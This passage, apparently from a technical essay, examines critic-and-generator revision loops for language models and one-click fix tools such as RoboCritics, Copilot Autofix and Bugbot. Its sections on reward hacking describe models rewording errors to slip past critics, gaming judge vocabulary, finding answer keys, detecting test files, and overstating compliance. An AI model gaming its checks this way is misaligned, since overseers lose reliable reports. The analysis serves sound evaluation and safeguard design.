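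The researchers then tested single edits by asking for a fixed text to be lengthened or shortened by 1 to 50 words, and recorded the median change in length. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every tested request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much, but added too little. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction about 90 per cent of the time, but about one edit in five left the text further from the target.

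These response curves, as the paper calls them, looked much the same on a fresh set of texts. They were less useful for predicting edits in full loops. A model's own curve was off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve fitted to all the models. For six of the nine models in this test, guessing that the length would not change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

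Most failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one (85 per cent on exact-length tasks, 79 per cent on lexical tasks and 90 per cent on compositional tasks). Roughly half or more, depending on the task, ended with three identical drafts in a row. Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 20 times lower for a run made up of repeats than for a run with none, after adjustment for factors such as the remaining error. This is a correlation, and whatever prevents the repair may also cause the repetition.

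The dialogue history may be one cause of the repetition, since a prompt full of earlier drafts might lead the generator to reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues took 203 exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the whole history and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report. Without the history, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft at the next step, and GLM-4 9B was 49 points more likely. The new drafts were usually wrong too, and final success rose much less, from 10.8 to 21.7 per cent for Llama and from 3.3 to 8.3 per cent for GLM. Even the Llama gain could be due to chance, because one of two statistical tests fell just short of the usual threshold. On other tasks and models, the effect of removing the history ranged from a 61-point fall in the rate of new drafts to a 36-point rise.

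GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at least 98.8 per cent of cases on every kind of task, so mainly smaller or weaker models have trouble with exact feedback. The tasks are also narrow. Few real critics can give the remaining error as a number of words, and these programs did not check whether the text was still accurate or well written. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the same models would respond to criticism of a legal argument.

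### Wrong answers that survive good criticism

Many corrections require a new line of reasoning, which is harder than cutting four words. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a different research group, tested five models on problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with up to ten attempts at each. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a criticism using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter kept the final answer out of the criticism. The program left correct answers unchanged, so k was again 1.

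Accuracy rose quickly for two to four attempts, then levelled off below the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent below this target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still not solved some problems after ten attempts. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96 per cent of a sample. Claude failed to act on clear and accurate feedback in 63 to 100 per cent of these cases, depending on the test and on whether it used extended reasoning. Most of the other failures came from faults in the feedback. The 100 per cent figures include those for AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so they represent a handful of failures.

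Better feedback still helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME with detailed criticism, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), outside feedback raised the share of issues resolved on naturalistic examples from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one.

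It is unclear why the models in *Feedback Friction* held on to wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions they often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though eliminating the rejected options would eventually have left the right one. *Feedback Friction* found no consistent link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Making the sampling more random hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing a problem to another model may help. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to feedback.

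### Right answers that do not survive a challenge

Models can also change their answers too easily when challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models and seven classification tasks. After a model answered a question, a simulated user replied with a challenge that contained no evidence about the answer, such as "Are you sure?", and the model either confirmed its answer or changed it. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 per cent.

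The wording made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. GPT-4 was one of the steadier models, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points. It changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and only 10.4 per cent of its right ones, but because about 88 per cent of its first answers were right, it changed more right answers than wrong ones.

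These models are long out of date, but Zhang found a similar effect in 2026 with 11 open models and five different instructions to revise. On yes-or-no reading questions, all five instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch answers added more errors than corrections. An unreliable critic's false alarms put the generator in a similar position, so the wording of a critic's report may affect k as well as f.

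### Round limits and rollback

The right number of revision rounds depends on whether a reliable signal ends the loop. Without one, most of the benefit comes early. *GIER* (2025) tested a refinement method over five rounds. On a scientific fact-checking task, the recall of supporting evidence improved by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7 per cent in the first three rounds, barely changed in the fourth and fell slightly in the fifth. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped helping after the first pass, and recommends using the computing time for fresh answers or outside checks. A limit of one to three rounds is therefore sensible for self-critique, and no revision may be better when the first drafts are already good.

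With exact feedback, such a low limit would reduce success rates. If Jiang and colleagues had stopped after three revisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have succeeded on 24.8 per cent of the exact-length tasks instead of 70.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 84.3 per cent instead of 99.6. But much longer runs rarely helped. The team continued 144 failed runs up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of room in the model's prompt, and the rest were still failing at the end.

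A generous limit therefore works best with a check for repeated drafts. If a draft comes back unchanged, the program can try another model, start from a fresh draft, or stop and mark the output as unfinished. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) similarly suggests that, when polishing scientific abstracts, the program stop once the changes between drafts become small. This saves effort when the text is already sound, but a generator stuck on an error also stops changing its text, so the program needs to record when the loop ends without a clean report.

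The latest draft is not always the best one either. Suppose a third draft of the lamp summary had exactly 100 words but brought back the claim of a 40-hour battery life. If the loop reached its round limit there and returned that draft, the shop would get a serious factual error instead of a text four words too long. Rollback, which means going back to an earlier saved draft, avoids this. The program stores each draft with its report and returns the one with the least serious findings. Counting findings would not be enough here, since each of the two drafts has one.

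If the critic's reports are reliable, the best saved draft can't get worse from one round to the next, even when some revisions make the text worse. If the critic overlooks the battery claim, the program will choose the wrong draft, and a large pool of drafts gives it more chances to pick one that scores well with the critic without being better. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats the loop as a control system, like a thermostat, and measures both final accuracy and how often corrections overshoot or oscillate. If either happens often, the last draft may not be the best one.

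Another way to protect correct drafts is to decide in advance which drafts to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to do this using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 per cent with no revision, 72.3 per cent when it revised everything and 86.0 per cent with the classifier. On causal reasoning, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored only 56.1 per cent with the classifier, compared with 83.7 per cent when it revised everything. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because it is unclear from the available records whether every classifier was tested on separate data.

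Choosing among these rules requires estimating k and f for the task. Reitich recommends recording whether each output was right before and after every step, which gives both numbers directly. To do this, someone must judge a sample of drafts independently of the critic and repeat the measurement when the tasks change. Rates from one mixture of easy and hard problems can give poor predictions for another.

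## What a clean report proves

A critic loop is usually meant to end with a clean report, but that report shows the output is good only if three premises hold.

1. The criteria cover everything that matters about the output.
2. The critic detects breaches of those criteria.
3. Where the critic reported an error, revision removed the error itself and not merely the signs by which the critic recognised it.

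Premise 3 is necessary because real critics miss some breaches. If a critic caught every breach in every draft, any surviving error would appear in its next report. The generator also revises its drafts in response to the critic's reports, so the remaining errors may be harder for that critic to detect than the errors in a first draft.

### A counterexample to each premise

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a security scan that missed the removal of a safeguard. A user asked a model to simplify some code, and the model deleted a function that checked what people typed before it reached a database. Security scanners compare code with known patterns of vulnerability. The remaining code matched none of them, and no rule required the deleted function to exist, so the scanner applied its rules correctly and found no new problem.

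Critics can also miss breaches of an explicit rule. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write small research projects and grade them against a 26-item rubric, which gives a project zero if its main paper uses invented data. To test the graders, Alexander took one high-scoring project, planted a different fault in each of seven copies, and had every model grade each copy three times. The table gives average marks in per cent for the original and five of the copies.

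| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Adjustment described in the paper but missing from the code | 77 | 77 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong main result | 82 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 80 | 88 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
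| Wrong data source named | 83 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Haiku gave full marks to the invented data, and Gemini gave full marks to a paper with the wrong main result. The marks are an imperfect guide to which faults the graders detected, since a grader could detect one and deduct only a point or two. GPT-6 Sol clearly lowered its mark for the missing adjustment, but many of the other drops are no larger than the usual difference between repeated gradings of the same project, almost four points.

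Premise 3 fails when the generator learns which wording the critic scores highly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a program repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions and a judge model scored the resulting explanations. After one rewrite adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

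### One hundred clean reports

Suppose a loop handles 100 lamp summaries, and 20 of the first drafts contain a false claim. The critic flags 14 of the 20, a recall of 70 per cent. The generator corrects 10 of those and rewords the other 4 so that the critic no longer flags them. For example, "lasts 40 hours" might become "lasts all weekend", which is also false for a 14-hour battery but leaves no figure to compare with the specification sheet. All 100 summaries now have clean reports, but 10 still contain a false claim. The critic missed 6 of these, and revision hid the error in the other 4.

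If d is the share of defective first drafts, r the critic's recall and h the share of reported errors that revision hides, the share of defective outputs at the end is

d(1 − r) + d·r·h

which is 0.06 + 0.04 here. The loop has halved the number of defective summaries, from 20 to 10. Its records, however, list 14 problems found and 14 resolved. Better detection would not be enough to fix this. A critic that reported all 20 errors would still leave nearly 6 defective summaries if revision hid the same share of them.

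Clean reports are also not equally reliable. Of the 86 summaries that passed the first check, 6 are defective, or about 7 per cent. Of the 14 that passed only after revision, 4 are defective, or about 29 per cent. With these numbers, someone who has time to check only a few summaries should start with the revised ones. They can identify those only if the program has kept the earlier reports.

The count assumes that the critic raises no false alarms and that revision adds no new errors. Suppose instead that the critic also flags 8 of the 80 sound summaries, and that the generator's rewrites of 2 of them contain new errors the critic can't detect. Then 12 of the 100 clean reports are for defective summaries.

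Revisions sometimes introduce new errors. In Alexander's experiment, 26 of 294 revisions stopped a working project from running, and in 24 of those cases the writer had run out of time or tool calls. In another run, Haiku gave a project by Gemini 99 per cent, with a single comment about the discussion section. Gemini damaged two typesetting commands while rewriting that section and used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them, and the mark fell to 89. A critic can easily detect this kind of damage by running the project, but a new factual error in a readable paragraph is much harder to detect.

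### Reward hacking inside a loop

A generator that revises until the critic raises no more objections will keep any wording that passes, whether or not the text is better. This reward hacking can hide an error without any intent to deceive.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each run, one model acted as both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. The judge marked the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran for five rounds. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays with the same rubric. Three of them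 marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. One published run suggests that the judge's marks were only loosely related to the text. The first rewrite mostly rephrased existing sentences, but the mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. Later the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7 between two consecutive versions that were practically identical.

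The judge in the loop could see earlier drafts and reports. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave marks close to the human ones, so using a model as judge does not by itself explain the gap. The researchers varied whether the author and the judge saw one earlier round or three. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role then saw more rounds than when both saw one. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, though the experiment did not test this directly.

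GPT-4's marks were also too high, but the gap was smaller, and the human marks rose in the later rounds.

The evidence from newer models is more favourable to the loop. In Alexander's experiment, the graders inside the loops raised their average mark from 59 to 76 per cent over three submissions. When the six models other than the writer marked the first and final projects, their average rose from 58 to 73, so most of the gain remained. However, the six usually included the grader that had advised the writer, and no person marked the projects. The set-up also lacked the shared history that mattered in 2024, because the writer began each revision in a new session and the grader saw only the current project.

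Weaker models still overrated their own work. Haiku scored its own final projects 37 points higher than the other six graders did, and Gemini scored its own 23 points higher. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 scored their own projects 3 and 7 points lower, respectively. Part of this is general leniency or strictness, since the models that scored themselves high also tended to score others high.

Lenient graders can also end improvement early. Gemini gave full marks to 51 per cent of the projects it graded, and projects that started with full marks usually kept them in later rounds. Opus 5.5 never gave more than 94 per cent. But a strict grader is not necessarily more accurate. On 56 student projects, Opus's totals averaged 41 points below those of human teaching assistants, while Gemini's averaged 10 points below.

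*STRIVE* (2026), which tests how well models write and judge material at different levels of plausibility, reports that refinement helps with judges from two model families. Its figures for the commercial generators are less clear. In one comparison of single drafts with refined ones, the success rate rose from 28.3 to 74.8 per cent with a GPT judge but fell from 51.7 to 48.7 per cent with a Qwen judge.

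An imperfect judge does not always mislead a revision loop. Wahi gives the example of a judge that always adds the same constant to a draft's true quality. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks drafts correctly, so a draft that scores higher is better. The risk comes from errors that rank bad drafts above good ones, provided the generator can produce those drafts.

### Damage outside the criteria

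A loop can also improve the quality it measures while damaging another. Pan, He and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Pan, Jones and colleagues in which a loop revised tweets to make them more engaging. In tests with simulated readers, the tweets also became more toxic.

Security flaws can build up in code in a similar way. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with 10 programs in C and Java that had passed several security scanners and an expert review. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request: to make it faster, add features, improve its security or simply make it better, producing 400 versions in all. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. That increase must be relative to an early revision, because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities. Programs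 averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for better security to 38. In one program, a request for speed led the model to remove a check on memory limits in the first round. By the seventh round, the program could use memory it had already released. Only 27 per cent of the rounds that asked for better security brought a net improvement.

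Scanners and people examined every version, but the model never received their findings, so the experiment had no critic in the loop. The results show what can happen when a model revises repeatedly without feedback, but they provide little evidence about whether a critic would have prevented it.

Chen and colleagues added the missing check. They first found a similar decline with GPT-4o and no safeguards. After ten rounds, 43.7 per cent of runs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. They then compared several safeguards using GPT-5-Nano. One rejected any revision in which a scanner found a new vulnerability. After the last round, Claude Opus 4.5, which had no influence on the revisions, looked for weakened defences that the scanner's rules did not cover. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended less secure than they began.

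| Safeguard | Less secure, by the scanner's count | Less secure, by the separate reviewer's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Tests must pass | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Both tests and scanner | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0.0 | 2.1 |

When the scanner was the safeguard, it found no runs that became less secure, but the reviewer judged that one in five did. The evidence that the scanner made things worse is weaker. The percentages fit 96 runs per safeguard, which would mean that 12 runs became less secure without the scanner and 20 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that clean scans led the model to make larger changes, but the total amount of code changed was about the same with and without the scanner. The reviewer is also a language model and may have misjudged some programs.

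The full system lists the parts of the program that protect it, such as permission checks, and rejects any revision that removes one of the most important ones. It also runs the tests and the scanner and limits the size of each change. The system addresses premise 1 by adding a missing criterion, but this reduced the share of requested changes the model completed to 77 per cent, from 100 per cent with no safeguard.

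### Keeping the critic apart from the generator

The easiest remedy is to give the critic a fresh session. The copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time is evidence that this helps, and *Cross-Context Review* found the same advantage in error reports. A fresh session removes the shared history, but not a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes.

A critic can catch more wrong answers if it answers the question itself before reading the model's answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge with no reference answer tends to score how plausible an answer looks. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, down from 71.9 per cent. This method suits questions with one answer that the judge can work out. It would be harder to apply to an essay, where two good versions may have little in common.

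The critic can also be a different model from the generator. In Alexander's experiment, 15 of Haiku's 21 first projects broke the rule against invented data. Haiku gave its first projects 54 per cent on average, while Opus 5.5 gave them 2 per cent. When Opus advised Haiku on its revisions, the other graders gave the final projects 45 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when Haiku advised itself. A weaker critic did not help a strong generator. GPT-6 Sol's final projects averaged 91 per cent with Haiku's advice and 95 per cent with Opus's. Each of these averages covers only three runs.

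A second critic helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the count of 100 summaries, a second critic that caught half of the 10 remaining errors would leave 5. But if it also relied on comparing figures with the specification sheet, it would miss all 4 hidden errors. The planted faults suggest that several models can overlook the same fault.

Hidden tests check software in ways the generator has not seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. All the leading agents scored at or near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

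Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing hidden tests does not by itself prove reward hacking, because the agent may have made an honest mistake. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives clearer cases, including programs that behave differently when they detect the name of a test file. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to use the software, because a faulty program has passed the visible tests either way.

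Hidden tests may add little for catching cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with a language model acting as judge and with a check for edited test files. The judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests are more useful for estimating how often a program that passes the visible tests will fail in use.

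Developers can also hide criteria that have nothing to do with software tests. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that revise a model's instructions for tasks such as reviewing contracts. In an earlier version, agents had found stored answer keys, and a 100 per cent pass rate concealed a true rate of 68. In the redesigned system, the models that propose changes see only training cases, while a fixed set of other cases stays hidden. The system issues a warning when

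R_train rises and R_hidden does not

where R_train and R_hidden are the pass rates on the two sets. It also includes some cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Fixed checks have the last word, and a judge model can't approve a change they have rejected. This is one engineer's account of systems in use, without a controlled comparison, and the sets contained between 9 and 100 cases.

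A hidden test stops being hidden once its failures are sent back to the generator, which can then revise until the test passes, as it did with the visible ones. Developers can use a hidden test to estimate how many defective outputs remain or to block a release, but after using it to guide repairs, they need new cases to judge the result.

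## How a one-click fix works

In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) describe each step of a one-click fix in a system that lets people without robotics training program a robot arm. Commercial coding tools have similar buttons but differ in what the user sees before a change takes effect.

### From a request to a flag

A RoboCritics user types a request, such as putting a green apple in a white box. The generator, GPT-4o, writes a program from a short list of ready-made commands, such as moving the arm to a point, opening the gripper, reducing the speed or avoiding an object. The user chooses which critics to switch on and presses "Run Code". A simulated arm then carries out the program while the system records its trajectory. Each entry gives the time, the joint angles, the positions of the arm's rigid segments (its links) and the distances between them.

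Five critics, all ordinary software, check the recording. Each returns a flag of OK, Warning or Error, with an explanation and a hint for fixing the problem.

| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space usage | The volume the arm's links occupy over the whole run | More than half the allowed workspace | Beyond the workspace boundary |
| Collision | The distance between the gripper and nearby objects, treated as boxes | Closer than a set distance | The boxes overlap |
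| Joint speed | The speed of a point on each link | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Gripper pose | How fast the gripper moves in the direction its fingers point, which could spear someone | Score reaches a lower limit | Score reaches a higher limit |
| Pinch point | The gap between pairs of links, where a hand could get trapped | Narrower than a safe distance | Narrower than a minimum distance |

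The critics need the recording because a move command gives only a destination. Separate software works out how the joints should turn to get there, so the code alone doesn't show that the elbow will swing too fast on the way.

The joint-speed critic works as follows.

1. It sets the flag to OK.
2. For each entry after the first, it calculates the time in seconds since the previous entry, Δt.
3. For each link, it finds how far a reference point has moved and calculates the speed, v = ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ / Δt, where pₜ is the point's position at entry t.
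4. If v is above the robot's maximum, it returns Error and stops.
5. If v is above the recommended speed but not the maximum, it changes the flag to Warning and continues.
6. At the end of the recording, it returns the flag.

If a point on the forearm moves 6 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 metres per second. The recommended limit is 1 metre per second, so the critic returns at least a Warning.

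Even exact rules like these can miss problems. The joint-speed critic measures how fast a point travels rather than how fast the joint turns, so it can miss a joint that spins quickly while the point hardly moves. The collision critic checks the gripper but not the rest of the arm. The simulator also takes the positions of objects from a fixed file, so all five critics could return OK for a program that makes the real robot hit a box someone has moved.

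### From the click to a new program

When the joint-speed critic returns a Warning, the user sees a message and a Fix button. The message says that joint speed is above the recommended limit and suggests slowing the arm during its move commands, though the program may then take longer. If the user presses Fix, the system sends the message to GPT-4o, which can also draw on stored records of earlier requests, programs and findings. The revised program appears in the chat window. The user can read it, run a new simulation with the critics on, and send it to the physical arm when satisfied.

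The new simulation is optional. Pressing Fix produces a different program, but only another run can show whether the warning has gone.

GPT-4o tended to respond to speed warnings by adjusting the setting of the reduce-speed command until the warning disappeared, rather than trying a different movement. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the short list of commands. The warning message probably contributed too, since it recommended a lower speed without identifying which movement was too fast. Slowing the arm removes the hazard, so this is not reward hacking. But none of the five critics measured how long the task took, so none could flag a needlessly slow program.

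### Rules in the prompt or checks on a recorded run

Kim and colleagues compared this design with a simpler one in which the generator checks its own program. The test involved no users. In the simpler design, GPT-4o's prompt included the critics' rules and an instruction to revise anything that might break them. In the other, the critics checked each simulated run and sent back their findings. Both versions had up to five attempts at each task and stopped early if the model declared the program complete and made no further changes. The score is out of 10, with up to 2 points from each critic.

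| Task | Score with rules in prompt | Score with checks on simulated run | Attempts with rules in prompt | Attempts with checks on simulated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The comparison is biased towards the second version in two ways. The critics that scored the programs had also guided the second version's revisions, so the gain shows that the model could act on their findings but not that an independent judge would find the programs safer. The second version also used about twice as many attempts, and some of its gain may have come from the extra revisions. The average difference of 1.3 points is also weak evidence because there were only three tasks and the two versions tied on one.

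The score also leaves out whether the robot did its job. An arm that barely moved could score well without touching the apple.

The comparison does give some evidence against relying on the prompt alone. With the rules in its prompt, the model often described its program as compliant, for example by noting that it had reduced the speed for safety, when the simulated run was still unsafe. Like the models that reviewed their own reasoning, it stopped early because it wrongly judged the work finished. The second version instead used all five attempts on every task and never reached a full score, so every run ended with unresolved findings. Neither version handled pinch points well, partly because the available commands and the arm's starting position left few ways to avoid them.

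### Design choices behind the button

Coding tools can keep a repair separate from the original code until someone accepts it. GitHub's Copilot Autofix and Cursor's Bugbot illustrate the main options. Copilot Autofix repairs problems that code scanning finds, usually with CodeQL, GitHub's program for detecting vulnerabilities. Bugbot is a code reviewer from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. Its Autofix feature sends the problems it finds to a separate agent for repair.

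GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes two versions of autofix. The original suggests one fix. The newer one, agentic autofix, assigns the problem to a coding agent that can read other files and revise its own repair. Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation describes two ways to deliver a fix and an option to turn Autofix off.

| | GitHub, suggested fix | GitHub, agentic autofix | Bugbot, new branch | Bugbot, existing branch |
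|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the repair | A scan of a pull request, or a "Generate fix" button | An "Assign to Copilot" button | A finding in a review | A finding in a review |
| Where the repair appears | Beside the alert | In a draft pull request | In a separate copy of the code | In the author's own copy |
| How to refuse it | Dismiss the suggestion | Close the draft | Leave the copy unmerged | Reverse the change |

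The buttons differ in whether they request a repair or apply one. When someone presses Fix in RoboCritics or "Assign to Copilot" on GitHub, the repair does not exist yet, so they have seen only the finding. The approval that matters comes later, when they run the program on the robot or merge the draft. A suggested fix in a pull request is already visible when the person decides whether to apply it. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* tells the developer to edit the suggestion if necessary, test it, commit it, then confirm that the tests still pass and the alert is gone.

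GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* lists ways the company's suggested fixes can fail. A fix can be in the wrong place, change what the program does, remove only part of a vulnerability or add a new one. It can also add a dependency on a software package that does not exist, under a plausible name the model made up. The developer may need to look beyond the highlighted line to notice such a package, because the fix can change a file that the original pull request did not touch.

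#### One fix or several

GitHub lets a developer commit a single suggestion for a code-quality problem or add it to a batch. Agentic autofix can repair several selected security alerts in one pull request, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). Batches save time, especially when several alerts have the same cause. But if one repair in a batch of eight breaks something, the reviewer has to work out which one, and may accept or reject all eight.

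#### Running the check again

In its July 2026 announcement of agentic autofix, GitHub says the agent reruns the original scan to confirm its repair before opening a pull request, typically within two to four minutes. According to the documentation, however, the agent reruns only a standard set of CodeQL checks, so it can't confirm repairs for alerts from an organisation's own rules or from a more extensive set of security checks. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* adds that the agent sometimes opens a pull request without having validated the repair and notes this in the pull request, so reviewers need to check for that note before assuming a draft has passed a scan.

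A second scan can show that the alert is gone, but the fix may also have removed a feature. In its own evaluation of Copilot Autofix, GitHub applies unedited suggestions for more than 2,300 alerts from public projects and checks whether each one removes the alert, causes a new alert, introduces a syntax error or changes the result of any of the project's tests. GitHub reports that many suggestions passed, but gives no percentage.

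By default, Bugbot reviews a pull request again each time it changes, but checks only what has changed since its last review. This keeps repeat reviews short, though Bugbot may never recheck code where the first review missed a bug. Cursor lets users turn this setting off so that every review covers the whole pull request.

#### Strictness and corrections in words

RoboCritics users can switch each critic on or off. Some wanted finer control over how far a fix went, or preferred to type their own correction. Typed instructions are useful when a critic finds a real problem but the proposed fix is wrong. If a robot keeps edging around an object, for example, a person can tell the model to lift the arm over it. GitHub's agent accepts such instructions as comments on its pull request.

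Code review tools allow finer control over strictness. Cursor offers several effort levels for Bugbot and lets teams write rules for it, such as one that forbids a certain function. Settings also determine whether a finding can block a merge. By default, Bugbot's findings produce a "neutral" result, which does not block the merge even if the team requires a Bugbot review. GitHub's scan fails a pull request for errors and for problems of high or critical severity, but passes one with only milder alerts.

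A generator that could edit these settings could weaken its own critic. Cursor guards against this by reading Bugbot's settings file from the code the pull request will merge into, so changes in the pull request can't affect how it is reviewed.

#### Suggesting a repair or applying it

In Bugbot's existing-branch setting, the agent adds its repair to the author's own copy of the code without waiting for a click. This triggers another review, which may lead to another repair. Cursor limits this setting to three attempts per pull request to prevent endless loops and recommends the new-branch setting. According to a reply to dtr00 on Cursor's forum, in *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*, the limit is three runs in 24 hours, and the new-branch setting has no limit, so the agent can produce a new repair after every change the author makes. The author can ignore those repairs without losing any work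 but has more of them to sort through.

The settings file can make Autofix more cautious than the team's main settings, but not less. It can move automatic repairs to separate copies or turn them off, but it can't turn them on.

Code changes are easy to undo because version-control software keeps earlier copies. Reopening a wrongly dismissed finding requires a separate control. On GitHub, dismissing an alert closes it everywhere in the project, and later scans do not raise it again for the same code. GitHub records the reason for the dismissal and lets users reopen the alert. For a robot, undo can restore the previous program but cannot put back a jar that the arm has knocked off the table, so the simulation has to come before the physical run.

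### Which findings deserve a person's attention

A Fix button saves work on each repair but also makes it easy to show people more findings than they can check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in a reviewer it trained for Codex, its coding agent. They accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. The reviewer should favour findings with a high value of

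P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P(correct) is the chance that the finding is right and P(incorrect) the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost avoided by catching a real problem, C_verification is the cost of a person's check, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong finding causes.

Suppose the reviewer suspects that a payment program charges a customer twice when the connection drops. It has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Catching the bug now would save 120 minutes of later work, checking the finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 15 minutes in distraction and lost trust. The value in minutes is

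0.70 × 120 − 10 − 0.30 × 15 = 69.5

so the finding is worth showing. Now suppose it has found a spelling mistake in a note inside someone's private research code, and is 95 per cent sure. Correcting the mistake saves one minute, checking it takes two, and a false alarm again costs 15. The value is

0.95 × 1 − 2 − 0.05 × 15 = −1.8

so the reviewer should leave it out, although this finding is much more likely to be right.

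Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth showing:

P(correct) = (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

For the double charge this is 25/135, or about 19 per cent. For the spelling mistake it is 17/16, which is more than 100 per cent, so no amount of certainty would justify showing it. A single confidence threshold for all findings would therefore be a poor rule. These figures are invented, and Trębacz and colleagues do not publish theirs. They call their balance between missed bugs and false alarms an opinionated guess and let developers adjust it with written instructions.

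The formula assumes that the person checks the finding. If they press Fix without checking, they save the 10 minutes, but a false alarm may cause an unnecessary change to working code, which can do far more harm than a 15-minute distraction. Developers who add a Fix button to an existing reviewer may therefore need to reconsider which findings to show.

Trębacz and colleagues use over-sensitive checks when training models to write code, since no developer has to spend time reading the false alarms. An unattended critic loop also saves developers that time, but its generator may act on the false alarms and spoil a correct draft.

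The reviewer also needs enough context to estimate whether a finding is right. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the whole project and letting it run code improved both recall and precision, and training it for review improved them further.

### What an accepted comment shows

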